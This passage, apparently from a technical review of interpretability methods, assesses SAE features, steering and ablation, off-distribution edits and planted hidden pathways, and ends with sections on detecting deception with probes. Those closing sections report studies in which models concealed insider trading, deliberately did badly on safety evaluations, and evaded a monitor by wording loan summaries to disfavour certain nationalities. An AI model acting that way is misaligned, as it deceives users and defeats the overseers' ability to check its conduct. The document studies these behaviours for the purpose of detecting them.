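| Combinations of feature and task | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median size) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Ablations with correct sign, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablations with correct sign, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
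| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The second row is for steering. A typical probe coefficient was between 22 and 36 times the attribution. With so few prompts per group, the coefficients are noisy, and noise alone can make them too large. Guo and colleagues therefore simulated the case where the two quantities were equal. In 20,000 simulations for each model, the median gap was always smaller than the observed one. Noise therefore can't explain the overall gap, although they could establish a gap for only 227 of the 756 individual combinations.

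The evidence that probes get the direction of steering effects wrong is weaker. Attribution and the probe coefficient had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of cases, but noise alone would have produced more disagreement. Among the 141 combinations where both were clearly different from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

The probe's ablation scores also look worse than guessing, which should be right about half the time. This is because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change whenever the feature is inactive at the last token. Many features fire only earlier in the prompt. Probes that averaged over all the tokens in the prompt rarely had this problem, but they still overstated the effects. Typical attributions were between 6% and 30% of the predicted change, and the predictions differed in sign from the attributions in 16% to 54% of cases.

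The predicted effect also depends on which other variables are in the regression. When the researchers gave the probe several token positions instead of one, the predicted effect of the same steering edit changed sign for 108 of 361 combinations. The attribution stayed the same because the model and the edit had not changed.

Attribution predicted the effects of very small edits almost exactly. In a separate test on 380 combinations chosen for their large probe coefficients, it was always closer than the probe to the actual effect of steering. But these edits typically changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1%. The effects of larger edits were harder to predict. When Guo and colleagues steered the FDFI-selected features by an amount equal to each one's highest observed activation, the effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 4% to 24%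 of cases. At five times that amount, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. Attribution was still usually closer than the probe, but a prediction that is off by half is little use for planning an edit. Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest observed value, well beyond the range where a gradient is a reliable guide.

The results also cover only the log-probability of one fixed answer. A feature could have little effect on that answer and still change the tone or topic of a long reply.

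### Labels tested both ways

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that had scored at least 0.8 in the original evaluation, and checked whether each neuron fired on all the words and phrases its label described, and on nothing else.

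On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and 50% of the phrases they fired on fitted the labels. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" failed to fire on "Thursday" in one of the test sentences. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as predicting when the neuron fires. The names swap if the neuron is treated as a detector of the concept.) These were among GPT-4's best labels, so the observational test alone gave reason for caution.

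For the interventional test, they needed tasks that depended on the concept in the label. GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, then giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran tests of this kind on unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and capital cities. They found no single neuron that could change the model's behaviour in this way, so they swapped larger and larger groups of neurons. They chose each group in one of three ways:

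- by how confidently GPT-4's labels linked the neurons to the concept
- by how strongly the neurons' activations correlated with words for the concept
- at random

Groups of neurons chosen by label did about as well as random groups on most tasks, though groups chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better. Groups chosen by correlation did far better than those chosen by label or at random. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect.

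The correlations came from activation records, without any intervention, yet they still identified neurons with a causal role. The records therefore contained causal information that was missing from GPT-4's labels, perhaps because the labels were inaccurate or because each described a single neuron when the concept was spread over hundreds.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compare the two sides of an SAE feature with a pair of scores. Both start from a list L of the 20 tokens that the feature promotes most according to VocabProj. The input score measures how often the feature fires on those same tokens. From each of up to 100 sentences that activate the feature strongly, they take the token with the highest activation. If T is the set of these tokens,

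S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce the listed tokens. They give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add ten times the largest activation on that prompt to the feature. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has N tokens, they calculate

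P = (1 − r/N) × p

S_out = P(with the edit) − P(without it)

Since N is very large, 1 − r/N is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the output score is roughly the post-edit probability of the highest-ranked token on the list.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both. One feature in layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Steering with it had little effect at first and eventually made the model repeat "school", as if continuing "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced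 a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

The low overlap partly reflects the definition of the input score. A feature that fires on tourism and promotes the names of destinations has a clear meaning both by observation and by intervention, but its input score would be low because the tokens it fires on differ from the tokens it promotes. Abstract features such as deception, which could fire on almost any word, would have the same problem. The scores are good evidence that features seldom fire on the tokens they promote, but weaker evidence that a feature with a clear observational meaning seldom has a clear effect.

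The output score also depends on a very large edit, which may push the model into a state that no text would produce. This matters less when choosing features for steering, because steering often uses large edits.

### SAE steering against other methods

Much of the debate over whether SAE features are useful for steering concerns AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model rates each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply gets zero if it fails completely on any of them. In the original results, SAE features did worse than much simpler methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the SAE test on Gemma-2-9B, first with all the features and then with only those whose output score was at least 0.1:

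| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to the internal state) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (small trained additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| DiffMean (difference between average states with and without the concept) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
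| SAE features with high output scores | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the original result. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from a different sample of instructions or from inconsistency in the model that rates the replies. The filtered score also averages only the concepts whose features passed the filter, while the other methods were scored on every concept.

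Liu and colleagues account for this by plotting the steering score against the share of concepts that a filter keeps. On 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, they compared the output score with a filter based on their own descriptions of each feature's inputs and effects. The area under the curve for their filter was 30.5% higher than for the output score and 23.2% higher than for no filter. By these figures, the output score did about 6% worse than no filter. The output score may work better on the larger model that Arad and colleagues tested, or its advantage may be less general than their results suggest.

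In *Steering LLMs?*, a May 2026 reassessment of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen got better results for SAEs with a mostly observational method. They matched SAE features in Gemma-2-9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users had put on Stack Exchange posts. For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's firing frequency in a post predicted the tag, using a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped features with very low output scores and kept the 50 best matches for each forum. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used the same method to choose one strength for all features.

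On several forums, the selected features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA favours the SAEs, because they were tested on tags that matched an SAE feature especially well, while LoRA was tested on AxBench's own concepts. Simple tags may also have been easier in general, since prompting did better with them than with the usual labels.

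With carefully chosen features, SAE steering therefore works considerably better than the first AxBench results suggested, but a plain request in the prompt is still more effective. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for testing labels than for controlling products.

### Finding candidates by observation

Defenders of observation can accept that it doesn't determine the effect of an edit and still argue that it is a good way to find features worth editing. Jørgensen and Hansen's results support this argument. When they removed the output-score filter, the only causal step in their selection, steering got only modestly worse, which surprised them because a correlation doesn't normally guarantee an effect. The success of correlation in Huang and colleagues' experiment also supports the argument.

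Guo and colleagues compared six ways of choosing up to ten features to ablate together, testing each set on new prompts in 28 combinations of model and task. In all 28, sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by simpler statistics about the model's output, namely correlation, a rank test and probe coefficient. Attribution also beat FDFI, which uses only observed states and outputs, in 23 of the 28, but the average difference was too uncertain to establish an advantage. On Gemma-2-2B, the FDFI sets had larger effects on average. A good observational method can therefore find features that have large effects when ablated.

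FDFI is much worse at ranking features than at selecting them. Guo and colleagues also checked whether, among the features FDFI had selected, it ranked the one with the strongest response to steering first. For small edits, it did so in 4 of 28 cases, hardly better than the 3.3 expected from random choice, while attribution did so in all 28. With edits the size of each feature's highest activation, attribution was right in 16 cases and FDFI in 3. At five times that size, attribution was right in only 5. In the example about Turkish, both features were among the 39 that FDFI selected, but it ranked the more important one 23rd.

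A list of features chosen by correlation will leave out any that don't fire in the recorded text, because their correlations can't be computed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found inputs that activate many such features only by starting from the tokens the features promoted. The list could miss features related to deception if the recorded text contains few examples of deception.

A researcher who wants to know what the example deception feature does can still sensibly start with the 270 passages on which it fires. After choosing an output to measure, such as the log-probability of an accusation, the researcher could estimate the effect of ablating the feature with only one backward pass per passage. The same backward passes would give estimates for every other feature in the dictionary at that layer. The researcher could then ablate the few features with the largest estimates and measure the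 actual effects.

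## Whether interventions show a feature's natural role

Ablating a feature shows what the model does in the edited run, which may differ from what the feature does in ordinary use. The edit may have produced an off-distribution state, one the model would not reach on natural text. Training shaped the later layers only through states that text produces, so their response to other states is a by-product and may have little to do with the feature's usual role. A sceptic could say that when Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, this showed only the effect of a very large edit, and that we still don't know what the feature contributes when somebody writes about San Francisco.

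### How edits leave the natural states

Even a modest edit can produce an off-distribution state, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a state has two entries and the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural. Copying the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre, although each entry has a natural value. The researchers prove that such swaps always produce natural states only if every combination of the entries' natural values is natural. Features that tend to fire together, as "fraud" and "deception" might, don't meet this condition.

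They also measured how far edited states were from natural ones in Llama-based language models for three common operations: adding the difference between two average states, replacing a state with its SAE reconstruction, and swapping a learned subspace between two inputs. The last is distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the subspace so that a swap changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. In all three cases, the edited states were further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural states was. A model running on SAE reconstructions may therefore be off-distribution before anyone alters a feature.

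### Harmless and harmful departures

A departure is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the later layers. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v from the null space of W, then Wv = 0, so W(h + v) = Wh and nothing afterwards changes. Similarly, if later layers use only the sign of some component, raising it from 2 to 5 has no effect, even if 5 never occurs alongside the rest of that state.

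A departure can be harmful if it opens a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Grant and colleagues give an example with a state of four entries, which feeds three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. There are two natural states in each class. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5):

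| | State | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A₁ | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Natural A₂ | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Natural B₁ | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Natural B₂ | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B₁ after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B₂ after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit produces the intended output in both cases. But in the edited B₁, the whole score comes from u₃, which is 0 on every natural state. In the edited B₂, the units have exactly the values they have on A₁, so the rest of the computation is ordinary.

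Grant and colleagues note that the effect disappears if one moves the edited state to the nearest point between the two natural A states, and they take this as confirmation that the departure from natural states caused it. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the network can also handle an average of natural states wrongly. Here the nearest point is the average of A₁ and A₂, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network gives that a score of 0 too.

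An edit that works in one context can also cause trouble in another. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number representing the context to the network. With their weights, natural states lead to C only if the context number is above 1.25 (they use a looser bound of 1), but after the edit to B₁, 0.75 is enough. Someone who tested the edit only below 0.75 would always see the intended answer.

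### A penalty for unnatural states

To keep edits closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues change how DAS learns its subspace. Each swap is meant to produce a state in which certain variables have certain values. They average natural states that do have those values, and penalise the edited state ĥ for differing from this average, h*:

penalty = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on the penalty brought the edited states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less successful. In a synthetic task with ten classes, replacing the usual training goal with a version of the penalty cut the distance from natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of swaps still succeeded. The penalty also gave better results than ordinary training when training used one group of classes and testing used another.

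Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty acts on both harmless and harmful departures, and that a small departure can still activate a hidden pathway. The method also needs natural examples labelled with the right values, so the researcher has to know the variables in advance. It also pulls states towards an average, and in their example the network misclassifies that average.

### The dispute over subspace patching

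The problem of hidden pathways was already the subject of a dispute about subspace patching, which copies a state's component along one or a few directions from one run to another. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a patch can succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest network turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x) and computes

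y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Here h₁ varies with the input but can't affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Only h₃ passes the input on to the output. Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, although h₃ is still 1.

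They found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing sentences about two people such as Mary and John. DAS found a direction that seemed to encode which name came first. The direction was in the hidden neurons of an MLP (a block of neurons within a layer) that earlier work had found unimportant for this task. Patching along it reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction was only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP increased the difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of test, with reductions of 140.7% before and 127.5% after they removed the part that doesn't affect the most relevant attention heads.

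Makelov and colleagues expected misleading directions to be common. This MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 entries of the state, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity can't affect the output. The researchers found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They recommended patching the residual stream instead and checking a direction's role in other ways.

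Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpreted as a failure to find anything. A logit difference can halve without changing the answer, as when a probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect still matters because several components often share a signal. Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment, on factual recall, because it trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so the direction would probably not work for other facts. They considered overlap with a null space ordinary geometry, since natural states can vary in directions that later layers ignore.

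They also calculated that the test used by Makelov and colleagues would reject h₃, the one genuine direction in the small network. Removing the part of (0, 0, 1) that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector preserves only 20% of the effect. But Makelov and colleagues define subspace patching with vectors of length 1, and when the vector is rescaled to that length, it preserves the whole effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, because removing the null space leaves only one direction in a network with a single output. The example therefore shows that the test can miss a misleading direction, but not that the test is too strict.

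The reply has a good practical point for GPT-2, because anyone who required a high success rate would have discarded a direction that changed 4.2% of answers. But the patch in the small network succeeds every time, so a high success rate isn't sufficient evidence either. To find out how well any test works, researchers needed real models in which they knew which successes were misleading.

### Planting hidden pathways

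Liu and Chen (2026) created such cases for *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit reads the input x̃ to a later MLP along a direction u and computes

a = ReLU(u · x̃ − b)

Liu and Chen set b slightly above the largest value of u · x̃ on their prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of them and doesn't change the model's answers. An edit that pushes u · x̃ above b activates the unit, which then affects the answer. They ran each edit with the planted units enabled and disabled. If the edit produced the intended answer only with the units enabled, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

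The main tasks were choosing a verb form after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing between "he" and "she". Liu and Chen compared detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

The obvious way to detect an intervention that succeeds through the wrong mechanism is to measure how far the edited state is from natural ones. On the pronoun task, two such distance measures did worse than guessing, with AUROCs between 0.21 and 0.46. The wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit.

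Their own signal, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), depends on what happens in later layers. For each later MLP neuron, they record its range on natural prompts with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the edit while holding every neuron within its range. If L is the logit difference after the edit, and L′ the difference when the neurons are also held in range,

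HPC = max(0, sign(L) × (L − L′)) / (median size of L on natural prompts)

A score of 1 means unusual neuron activity supplied as much support for the answer as the model typically has. In the four-entry example, this kind of test would flag the edited B₁, because holding u₃ at 0 would remove its whole score, but would not flag the edited B₂.

Some planted pathways added new units or drove existing neurons outside their ranges. A harder kind spread its effect over 128 neurons and kept each one in range, so that only the combination was unusual. For these, Liu and Chen also tried moving the later activity close to similar natural examples before holding the neurons in range. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and tasks:

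| Planted pathway | Distance from natural states | HPC | HPC with later activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units or out-of-range neurons | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Every neuron in range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen treat the high scores in the first row as a sanity check, because HPC is designed to find out-of-range neurons. The second row is the more informative test, and its results vary greatly. On the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector was reliably better than guessing.

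Methods that search for a successful edit are especially likely to find hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS for the pronoun task on models with the easier planted pathways, 81–100% of its successes relied mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carried the real signal, at least 92% of its successes depended on the planted pathways, even with the penalty.

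In models without planted pathways, the evidence is more favourable to interventions. For each standard type of edit, at most 0.8% of successes had an HPC above 1, even though some edits added an average difference at up to five times its normal strength. The main exception was DAS restricted to less important directions in Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task were above 1. Nobody knows whether those successes used the wrong mechanism, because later layers can compensate when neurons are held in range.

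These low rates count against the view that off-distribution effects are usually artefacts, but they don't exclude subtler problems. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes from the easier kind and at most 2.6% from the harder kind. The method also checks only MLP neurons at the last token and requires the model to choose between two answers. It would be hard to apply to a deception feature that affects the tone of a whole reply, because it's unclear which natural replies count as having the same output.

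### Naming the edit and the states

To define a feature's meaning by intervention, a researcher therefore has to specify the kind of edit, its size, and the states to which it applies. "Raising its activation from 0 to 6 on passages of dialogue makes accusations more likely" is specific enough for someone else to check, whereas "altering this feature makes accusations more likely" gives none of these details. The researcher should also compare the new activation with the feature's natural range. If the highest activation in the corpus is 8, steering that raises it to 26 tests something different from setting it to 6, even if both make accusations more common.

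How an edited run may differ from natural runs depends on the claim. The model can reach a lie by an unusual route if the claim is only that steering with a feature can make it lie. But if the claim is that the model uses the feature when it lies without steering, the edited run has to produce the lie in the same way as natural runs do.

### More natural edits

Making edits smaller is the simplest remedy. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under steering as a result of pushing states further from the manifold, the region where natural states concentrate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) argues for activation capping, which changes a state only after it has drifted into an undesirable region and so is less disruptive than adding the same vector everywhere. But small edits may have no visible effect, and they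 don't show what happens when a feature goes from inactive to strongly active. Gradient estimates also work best for small edits, so running those edits adds less information. Small edits can also mislead, since the edits that Liu and Chen found to succeed through the wrong mechanism were often closer to natural states.

Resampling an activation from real text prevents extreme values, but the new value may not fit the rest of the state, as in the example with the disc. Sampling only from similar passages would help, but the new value would then often be close to the old one, so the edit would test very little. Either way, the researcher learns nothing about activations stronger than those in the corpus.

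Swapping activations between two real inputs has a similar problem, because the edited run combines part of one input's state with the rest of another's. Suppose a logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0 on another. Copying a component from the first prompt into the second raises the difference from 0 to 1, while copying it the other way lowers the difference from 4 to 1. The component's effect is 1 by one measure and 3 by the other. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap of 2 to an interaction between the component and the rest of the model. They prove that

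|interaction| ≤ (change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature of the later computation)

so the gap is small when the two prompts produce similar states. For prompts that differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two measures ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. With less similar prompts on the task with two names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Closely matched prompts therefore make swaps more reliable, but the result applies only to the difference between those prompts. Good pairs are also harder to write for deception than for singular and plural nouns.

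A more ambitious remedy is to make steering follow the shape of the natural states. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, they report that the average states for the seven answers form a loop. Steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the loop, and probability jumps between days that aren't neighbours. When they steered along a curve fitted to the loop, probability moved through the days in order. Across weekdays, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve produced outputs that were on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than straight-line steering did. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar distortion in a model that predicts normally distributed numbers. Steering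 in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 makes the predictions too spread out when the mean reaches 500.

Weekdays have a known order, but nobody has identified a comparable structure for deception. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) avoids the need for one by training a diffusion model on internal states and using it to keep steered states natural. But following a curve or correcting a state usually changes many features at once, so the result shows what happens when the model moves between natural states rather than what a single feature contributes.

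If every edit had to be natural, researchers would also lose one of the main reasons to intervene. When two features always fire together on natural text, any edit that separates them creates a state that natural text never produces. To find out which of the two a model uses, as with the two channels in Calcott and colleagues' organism, a researcher has to accept an off-distribution state. The researcher can still keep the edit within each feature's natural range, repeat it in many contexts, and check whether the later layers do anything they don't do in natural runs with the same output.

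## Which definition each safety claim needs

A monitor that flags deceptive emails can work without edits to the model, so it avoids the off-distribution states that edits can cause. Other safety claims can't be tested without edits, so a single definition of a feature's meaning is unlikely to suit them all. For example, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* adopts a two-part definition from Freiesleben, under which part of a model represents a concept if it activates on instances of the concept and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. The second condition is unnecessary for a detector, and the first is too weak because a feature that activated on every passage would meet it.

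Five claims that people might make about a deception feature need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| When the feature fires, the text involves deception | Precision on the kind of text the monitor will read |
| When it fires, the model represents itself as deceiving someone | Cases where the topic of the text and the model's own conduct differ |
| The feature drives deceptive behaviour | Edits to the feature in situations where it naturally fires |
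| Removing the feature removes the behaviour | Ablation across the situations in which people will use the model |
| When the feature is silent, there is no deception | High recall on realistic cases of every important kind |

### Alarms and the base rate

A claim about the text needs only observational evidence. If the later layers ignored the feature completely, its alarms would be exactly as accurate.

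The evidence does have to come from the deployment distribution, the text on which the monitor will run. In the example with 10,000 passages, 1% involved deception and one alarm in three was correct. Suppose the monitor now reads a million passages, of which 0.1% involve deception, and the feature's firing rates stay the same:

true alarms = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

false alarms = (180 / 9,900) × 999,000 ≈ 18,164

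precision = 900 / 19,064 ≈ 4.7%

For half of the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1.8% to 0.09%.

The false-alarm rate can also change. Suppose 5% of the honest passages are conjuring tutorials, and the feature fires on 60% of those. Even if it still fires on only 1.8% of the other honest passages, precision falls to 1.9%.

A precision of 4.7% may still be useful, depending on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer has to read about 21 flagged passages to find one that involves deception, compared with about 1,000 passages chosen at random. But a system that automatically blocked every flagged passage would block 18,164 honest ones.

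Adding a second detector can help if the two make different mistakes. If the second has the same error rates as the first and their errors are independent, 71% of the passages that set off both would involve deception, but only 81% of deceptive passages would set off both. The improvement is much smaller if both detectors fire on the same conjuring tutorials.

### SAE probes and plain probes

If only detection matters, an SAE feature should be judged against a probe trained directly on the model's internal state. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

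To build an SAE probe, the researchers picked the features whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a logistic regression on them. The plain methods were logistic regression on the internal state and four alternatives, including a small neural network. For each task, the researchers chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data, first from the plain methods alone and then with SAE probes added. They compared the two choices on separate test data, so that SAEs weren't credited with wins that could be identified only from the test results.

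With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data were poor, but they found no average gain when they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Compared directly with logistic regression, SAE probes also showed no advantage when up to half the training labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

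SAE probes do have the advantage that people can read their features' labels. In a task to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, one of the eight chosen features was about materials for scientific experiments. A language model ranked the features by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the AUROC on the changed test data by 0.024. The same procedure raised the AUROC by 0.052 on a task about whether a text answers a question. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could also expose misleading patterns in a dataset.

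These results favour a plain probe when researchers already know which concept they want to detect and have labelled examples. They don't show how useful SAEs are for finding concepts that nobody thought to label. Even the rarest positive class was 50 times as common as deception in the monitor example. AUROC doesn't depend on how common the concept is, so a high score doesn't mean that most alarms will be correct.

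### Text about deception and a model that deceives

A feature that detects text about deception can easily pass for one that detects when the model is deceiving someone. Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts in which a model writes out a plan to lie and then lies, and 100 in which it honestly fixes some code. Both kinds of feature would separate the two groups perfectly. To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the topic of the text and the model's conduct differ:

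| Case | Text concerns deception | Model says something it believes false | Model tries to mislead its user |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans a lie in writing, then tells it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It fixes code and reports the result honestly | No | No | No |
| It accurately summarises a fraud trial | Yes | No | No |
| It gives an outdated fact that it takes to be current | No | No | No |
| It plays a lying spy in a game the user set up | Yes | Debatable | No |
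| It falsely reports that its code passed the tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| It selects true facts to give a false impression | No | No | Yes |

The fraud trial and the false test report are the most useful pair because a feature for deception as a topic should fire only on the first, and a feature for the model's own deception only on the second. The last row separates deception from lying.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deceptive responses from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used two simple training datasets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.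 At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

The probe generalises impressively from simple training data. But its 1% false-positive rate was measured on ordinary chats that had nothing to do with deception, so it doesn't show how often the probe would fire on an accurate summary of a fraud trial. Even if the rate stayed at 1%, only about 9% of alarms would be correct when 0.1% of responses are deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that the probes were promising but not yet a robust defence.

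### Which cases count as deception

The contrast cases are only useful if someone can label them correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example as deceptive is therefore a claim about the model's beliefs and goals, which a transcript may not reveal.

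One scale of deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage misleads predators without the insect doing anything. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play could be like the opossum or like the poker player. One possible test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when its owner is clearly sceptical.

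Smith and colleagues describe a language model that raises the same question. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications, rewarded it for favouring some nationalities, and penalised it whenever a summary mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It could have planned to conceal the applicants' nationalities or picked up a habit of describing certain people harshly. An experimenter could test this by giving the model evidence that nobody will check the summaries, then seeing whether the wording changes. If the wording stays the same whatever the model has reason to believe about the reader, a habit is the better explanation.

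Role-play causes another problem. One prompt in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications. The insider-trading test has a similar weakness, because its prompt gives the model an elaborate role as a trading bot called Alpha.

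A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini abandon that identity. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, asking the model to stop role-playing nearly always made it call itself Gemini again. If the Qwen prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, and a deception detector should not flag it. A dataset that labelled the statement a lie would count the detector's correct result as an error.

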